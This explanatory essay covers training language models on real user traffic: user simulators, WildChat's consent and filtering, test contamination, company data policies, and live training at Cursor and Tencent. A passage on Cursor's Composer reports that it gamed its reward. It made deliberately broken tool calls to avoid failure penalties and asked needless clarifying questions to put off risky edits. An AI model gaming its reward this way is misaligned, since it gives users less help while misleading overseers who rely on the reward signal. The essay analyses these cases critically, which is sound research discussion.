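Users often dislike an answer without saying so. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulators to write down a private opinion before each follow-up. It consists of a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a note on whether the assistant followed the instruction, the type of reaction, and a few words of feedback. If $z$ stands for this opinion, $u$ for the next message and $c$ for the conversation so far, the simulator models

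$$p(z, u \mid c) = p(z \mid c)\; p(u \mid z, c).$$

WildChat contains the messages but not the opinions, so Gemini 3.1 Pro generated 238,636 opinions. It classified 14% of users' reactions as criticism, 1% as praise and the rest as neutral.

The rating can replace the separate judge in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with several kinds of simulated user, all with 4 billion parameters and all opening with real prompts, and tested it on WildBench:

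| Simulated user | Source of the score | Checklist items met | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 28.8% | – |
| Role-player | Separate judge | 39.8% | 5.26 |
| Role-player | Its own rating | 40.5% | 2.10 |
| Trained on messages only | Separate judge | 40.6% | 5.29 |
| Trained on messages and opinions | Separate judge | 41.1% | 5.48 |
| Trained on messages and opinions | Its own rating | 41.4% | 2.45 |

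Using the simulator's own rating cut the computation by more than half without lowering the score. Training the simulator on real messages helped much less than in the earlier experiment. With a separate judge, it added 0.8 points over a role-player that also used real openings, compared with the 4.9 points Suh and colleagues had found. Their simulators were more than three times as large and their assistant twice as large, which may explain the difference. But the newer result suggests that most of the improvement can come from training the assistant on real opening prompts with almost any simulated user.

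The simulators' ratings are only a rough guide to what people think. On 909 conversations that real users had rated, the new simulators' ratings correlated with the users' at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for role-players of the same sizes. An assistant could learn to please such a simulator without pleasing people, and having the simulator also grade the conversation removes one outside check. Naous and colleagues also used Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that wrote the opinions, to judge the finished assistants, and didn't test them with human users.

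## How is user traffic turned into training data, and at what risk?

Developers usually discard much of a chat log before training on it. To train their simulator, Suh and colleagues kept 301,396 of 837,989 WildChat conversations. Cleaning protects users and stops a few templates from dominating the data, but it can remove the vague, awkward and multilingual requests that labelers rarely write. Some companies also train on users' reactions to a live product, which gives a model new ways to score well without being useful.

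### Permission to use a conversation

Zhao and colleagues required WildChat's visitors to consent twice before using the chatbot. Visitors first agreed to the collection of their messages and technical details about their devices, the use of this data for research and product development, and its sharing with third parties. They then agreed separately, in a pop-up, to its publication.

ShareGPT's users published their conversations but never agreed to their use in training. Lambert and colleagues therefore used WildChat instead of ShareGPT in Tülu 3. They also dropped the ShareGPT part of UltraFeedback, which combines several datasets, and rejected HelpSteer2 because its prompts came largely from ShareGPT. A dataset can have a clear licence and still contain prompts from people who gave no permission, so developers have to trace each part to its source.

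Some people won't type anything confidential into a page that warns them about publication, so asking openly for consent keeps some prompts out of the data. Consent also covers only the person typing, not, for example, a landlord whose email a tenant pastes in.

### Removing personal details

Zhao and colleagues used Microsoft's Presidio tool together with a name-recognition program and their own rules to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web addresses from WildChat. They list ten languages that this process covered, but WildChat contains 68, so personal details may have survived more often in the other languages.

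Such tools look for details with a recognisable form, so they can miss other identifying information. Someone who mentions a rare illness, a small employer and the week of a court hearing may be identifiable without giving a name. Removing too much can also make a prompt meaningless. Many WildChat users ask about politicians, and a question about whether it is fair to call Barack Obama a fraud makes no sense without his name.

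The researchers also replaced each IP address with a *hash*, a code that stays the same for a given address without revealing it. They acknowledge that someone could use the hashes and browser details to link conversations by the same user. Linking increases the privacy risk, because facts from several chats may identify a person when no single chat does. But it also allows better experiments. Suh and colleagues used the hashes to put all of a user's conversations in the same training, validation or test set, so they never tested the simulator on people whose messages it had trained on.

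### From 837,989 conversations to 301,396

The version of WildChat that Suh and colleagues started from already excluded conversations that either of two classifiers had flagged as toxic. Judging by the size of the full release, that step removed about 202,000, or 19%. The table shows how many remained after each later step, for this version and for WildChat-4.8M, which they used to train a second simulator:

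| After this step | WildChat | WildChat-4.8M |
|---|---|---|
| Removing toxic conversations | 837,989 | 3,199,860 |
| Removing exact duplicates | 826,319 | 2,869,082 |
| Removing conversations also in the first log | – | 2,110,103 |
| Keeping only English | 474,405 | 1,016,665 |
| Removing formulaic openings | 301,396 | 247,830 |

Removing exact duplicates removed only 1.4% of the conversations in the first log. Restricting the data to English then removed 43% of the rest. That filter may suit an English-language experiment, but it is unrelated to prompt quality. It is also awkward to apply to prompts that mix languages, such as one from a WildChat user who asked in Chinese how to write a paper's "introduction", using the English word.

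The last step removed another 36%. Suh and colleagues dropped every conversation whose opening message contained a seven-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times in the log. This removes every copy of a commonly pasted template, so a model is never trained on the ingredients template or the exact format it requires. Beam's developers kept up to three copies, so their model could still learn from a popular template.

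The rule can also remove requests that people wrote themselves. "I want you to act as a" is seven words long and is probably common enough for the rule to remove any conversation that starts with it. A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as the log grows. A phrase that occurs 60 times in 474,405 conversations stays under the threshold, but at the same rate it would occur almost 130 times in a log the size of WildChat-4.8M's English part, and the rule would remove all of those conversations. This may explain part of the 76% loss in the larger log, which ended up with fewer usable conversations than the smaller one, though automated prompts probably explain more.

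A cap on prompts per user limits repetition more gently. If one developer's script sends 10,000 prompts and 1,000 other people send five each, the script accounts for two thirds of the log. A cap of 200 per user, similar to the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT's customers, cuts the script's share to below 4% without removing anyone else's prompts. But users can be hard to recognise. Zhao and colleagues found that some people's IP addresses changed mid-conversation, and everyone in an office may share one.

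Filtering for clarity does the most to make user prompts resemble labeler-written ones. Zhao and colleagues' examples of ambiguous prompts include "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975" and "make a ceer model paragraph". In the first, the user doesn't state what they want to know, and in the second, they don't specify what the paragraph should be about. A filter that required a clear, correctly spelled instruction, as Aya's guidelines did, would reject both.

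If a developer removes toxic, non-English, formulaic and unclear prompts, the remaining ones are polite, complete requests in English, much like those Databricks' employees wrote. Users would still have chosen the topics, but the model would get little practice with the prompts that labelers find hardest to imagine. It may be better to keep the unclear prompts and write more suitable responses to them.

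### Test questions and new answers

Training data can also contain questions from the tests that developers use to evaluate the model. To find these, Lambert and colleagues counted a test prompt as overlapping with a training prompt if more than half of the test prompt's tokens lay in eight-token sequences that appeared in both. This method catches simple variations, because a 40-token maths problem with one number changed in the middle still matches on 39 tokens. It misses paraphrases. The researchers tried embeddings instead, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from another question on the same subject.

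A search for overlap with safety tests led to the removal of 5.4% of WildChat's GPT-4 conversations, roughly 13,000 to 14,000. Copied jailbreaks are a likely reason for the overlap, since the same ones can end up in both chat logs and tests. Scores fell slightly after several rounds of such removals from the whole training mixture. The removals may have taken out useful examples, but the earlier scores may also have been too high because the model had trained on test questions.

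Zhao and colleagues took a simpler precaution by holding back 14,743 conversations for WildBench before releasing the rest. This keeps those conversations out of training, but the same users' other conversations may still be in the public log.

The final step is to decide whether to keep or replace the original answers. Lambert and colleagues usually kept answers by people or leading models and replaced weaker ones with answers from GPT-4o. They used only WildChat's GPT-4 conversations, a choice that affects the prompts as well as the answers, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 ran on separate pages and may have attracted different requests.

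Lambert and colleagues also removed data containing certain keywords, such as "OpenAI", presumably so that their model wouldn't claim to be another company's product. Such a filter can remove ordinary questions about OpenAI too.

### What companies may train on

Most user traffic never becomes public. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI among the tools that collect conversations to improve their responses. Most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default, according to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026).

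The table summarises the 2026 rules at three companies. For consumers, they come from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*:

| Company | Consumer chats | Business chats |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on them unless the user opts out; excludes Temporary Chats | No training by default; customers can opt in |
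| Anthropic | May train on them if the user's setting allows it; excludes incognito chats | Separate commercial terms; the consumer rule doesn't apply |
| Google | Trains on them while the Keep Activity setting is on; excludes temporary chats | No training outside the customer's organisation without permission |

OpenAI's business rule covers its API and its products for companies, schools and healthcare, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Google makes the same commitment to business, education and public-sector customers, and also promises that no human will review their content without permission.

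In 2025, Anthropic changed its rule for training on consumer chats. According to Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, Anthropic had trained only on the chats of users who turned a setting on, and switched to training on users' chats unless they turned it off. Anthropic describes the same setting as a choice to allow training. The default matters if many people never look at the setting.

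Anthropic keeps data for five years if users allow training and for 30 days if they don't, according to its *Updates to our consumer terms*. It doesn't use deleted conversations for future training. Longer storage means a leak could expose more data, even if no model ever trains on it.

The main settings have exceptions. Anthropic may use chats flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. When a user clicks thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. If a Gemini user with Keep Activity turned off sends feedback, Google may use up to the last 24 hours of that user's chats. Feedback may therefore add some conversations from people who otherwise keep theirs out of training, and these are likely to be unusually good or bad.

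Google also has people review some consumer chats and suggest better responses, which it uses to improve its models. This pairs users' prompts with human answers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Google disconnects the chats from users' accounts before reviewers see them, but keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

These rules make consumer chats much easier to train on than business chats, so a company's training prompts may under-represent the work its business customers do. InstructGPT's organic prompts came from API customers, whose data OpenAI now excludes from training unless they opt in.

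Outside researchers have access to neither kind of traffic. Users who let a company train on their chats haven't necessarily agreed to have them published, so researchers depend on logs like WildChat and on the companies' own summaries. They can't filter a company's log differently, or retrain its model without users' prompts, to see what changes.

### Training on live use

A company with a working product can train on users' reactions as well as their prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model tries to maximise

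$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, y)\big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer and $R$ is the reward. In training with a simulator, developers choose both the prompts in $D$ and the way of scoring answers. On live traffic, users supply the prompts, and what they do next determines much of the reward.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, trains its model Composer on user traffic. Cursor deploys a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with it, and turns their reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, runs its usual tests to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, which is short enough that the rewards apply to answers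 from nearly the same model that Cursor is updating. Jackson and colleagues prefer this to simulation because a programmer is much harder to simulate than the programmer's computer.

Cursor compared versions of Composer on live traffic. After the training, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no starting rates or margins of error, so it's hard to judge how much users would notice. The measures can also miss failures, because a bad edit can stay in place when nobody has spotted the mistake, and a user who gives up doesn't send a dissatisfied message.

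Composer also learned to exploit flaws in the reward. It uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example in which it called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failure. For example, suppose success scores 1 point, failure scores −1 and a discarded example scores 0. With a 30% chance of success, trying scores an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so a broken call is the better choice. Cursor fixed this by penalising broken calls.

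In the second case, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of editing had fallen, and adjusted the reward. This problem is harder to fix than a broken tool call because a question is sometimes the best response to a vague request. The reward has to distinguish questions the model needs to ask from those that only postpone the work.

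Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with on live traffic because real users want the work done. But in both cases the model avoided penalties while giving users less help, and the researchers credit their own monitoring with catching the second case. A reward based on user behaviour still depends on the developers' rules for turning that behaviour into a number.

### Learning from the code people keep

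Users' corrections can also serve directly as training responses. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Echo* with a code-completion model at Tencent Cloud. The model suggests code to insert at the user's cursor, so its prompt is the code before and after that point. Once the user edits another file or changes the surrounding code, the system takes whatever the user has left at the insertion point as the correct answer.

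That text is often much longer than a single suggestion, so another language model cuts it down to the part the user needed at the time. Further checks remove faulty code, passwords and personal information. Dong and colleagues also gave less weight to trivial completions, such as closing brackets, and to edits to which a language model assigned a low probability, such as large pastes. The cleaning favours typical behaviour, as it does with chat logs.

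More than 10,000 people used the product each day, making an average of 273 requests each. The main training set had 50,000 examples, equivalent to less than 2% of one day's requests. Over five months of improvements to the data pipeline, the share of suggestions that Tencent's developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. In a separate deployment, outside users accepted 25.0% of suggestions from the model trained on conventional data and 37.6% from the one trained on users' code, so the second model had evidently learned more than the habits of Tencent's own programmers.

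Acceptance can also rise if a model offers fewer weak suggestions. Some of Echo's training examples had an empty answer, to teach the model when to make no suggestion. Among Tencent's developers, the share of all code written by the model rose only slightly, from 35.2% to 38.3%. The increase shows that the model wasn't just making fewer suggestions, but its small size suggests that better timing or shorter suggestions contributed to the higher acceptance rate. When Dong and colleagues included too many empty answers, the model stopped making suggestions even when they would have helped, a problem similar to Composer's needless questions.

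Users' final code isn't always a good training target either. Dong and colleagues warn that it may be a quick workaround the programmer means to replace.

### Separating the prompts from the feedback

Neither project isolates the effect of organic prompts. Cursor's comparison combined real requests, rewards based on users' reactions and additional training. Echo changed both the code contexts and the answers, and its developers kept improving the filters during the five months. Echo's gain is still good evidence that the whole process works, especially since it carried over to outside users.

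Simulated training provides a cleaner comparison. Suh and colleagues improved their assistant by replacing invented openings with real ones while keeping the same judges. Cursor could run a similar test on live requests by training one copy of Composer on users' reactions and another on automatic tests of the code, so any difference would come from the feedback. To measure the effect of the prompts, it could keep the automatic tests and compare training on live requests with training on tasks its engineers wrote.

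For Echo, a strong model could complete the code in the same 50,000 places where users had left their own versions. Training one copy of a model on the strong model's completions and another on the users' code would show how much the users' corrections added beyond the real contexts.
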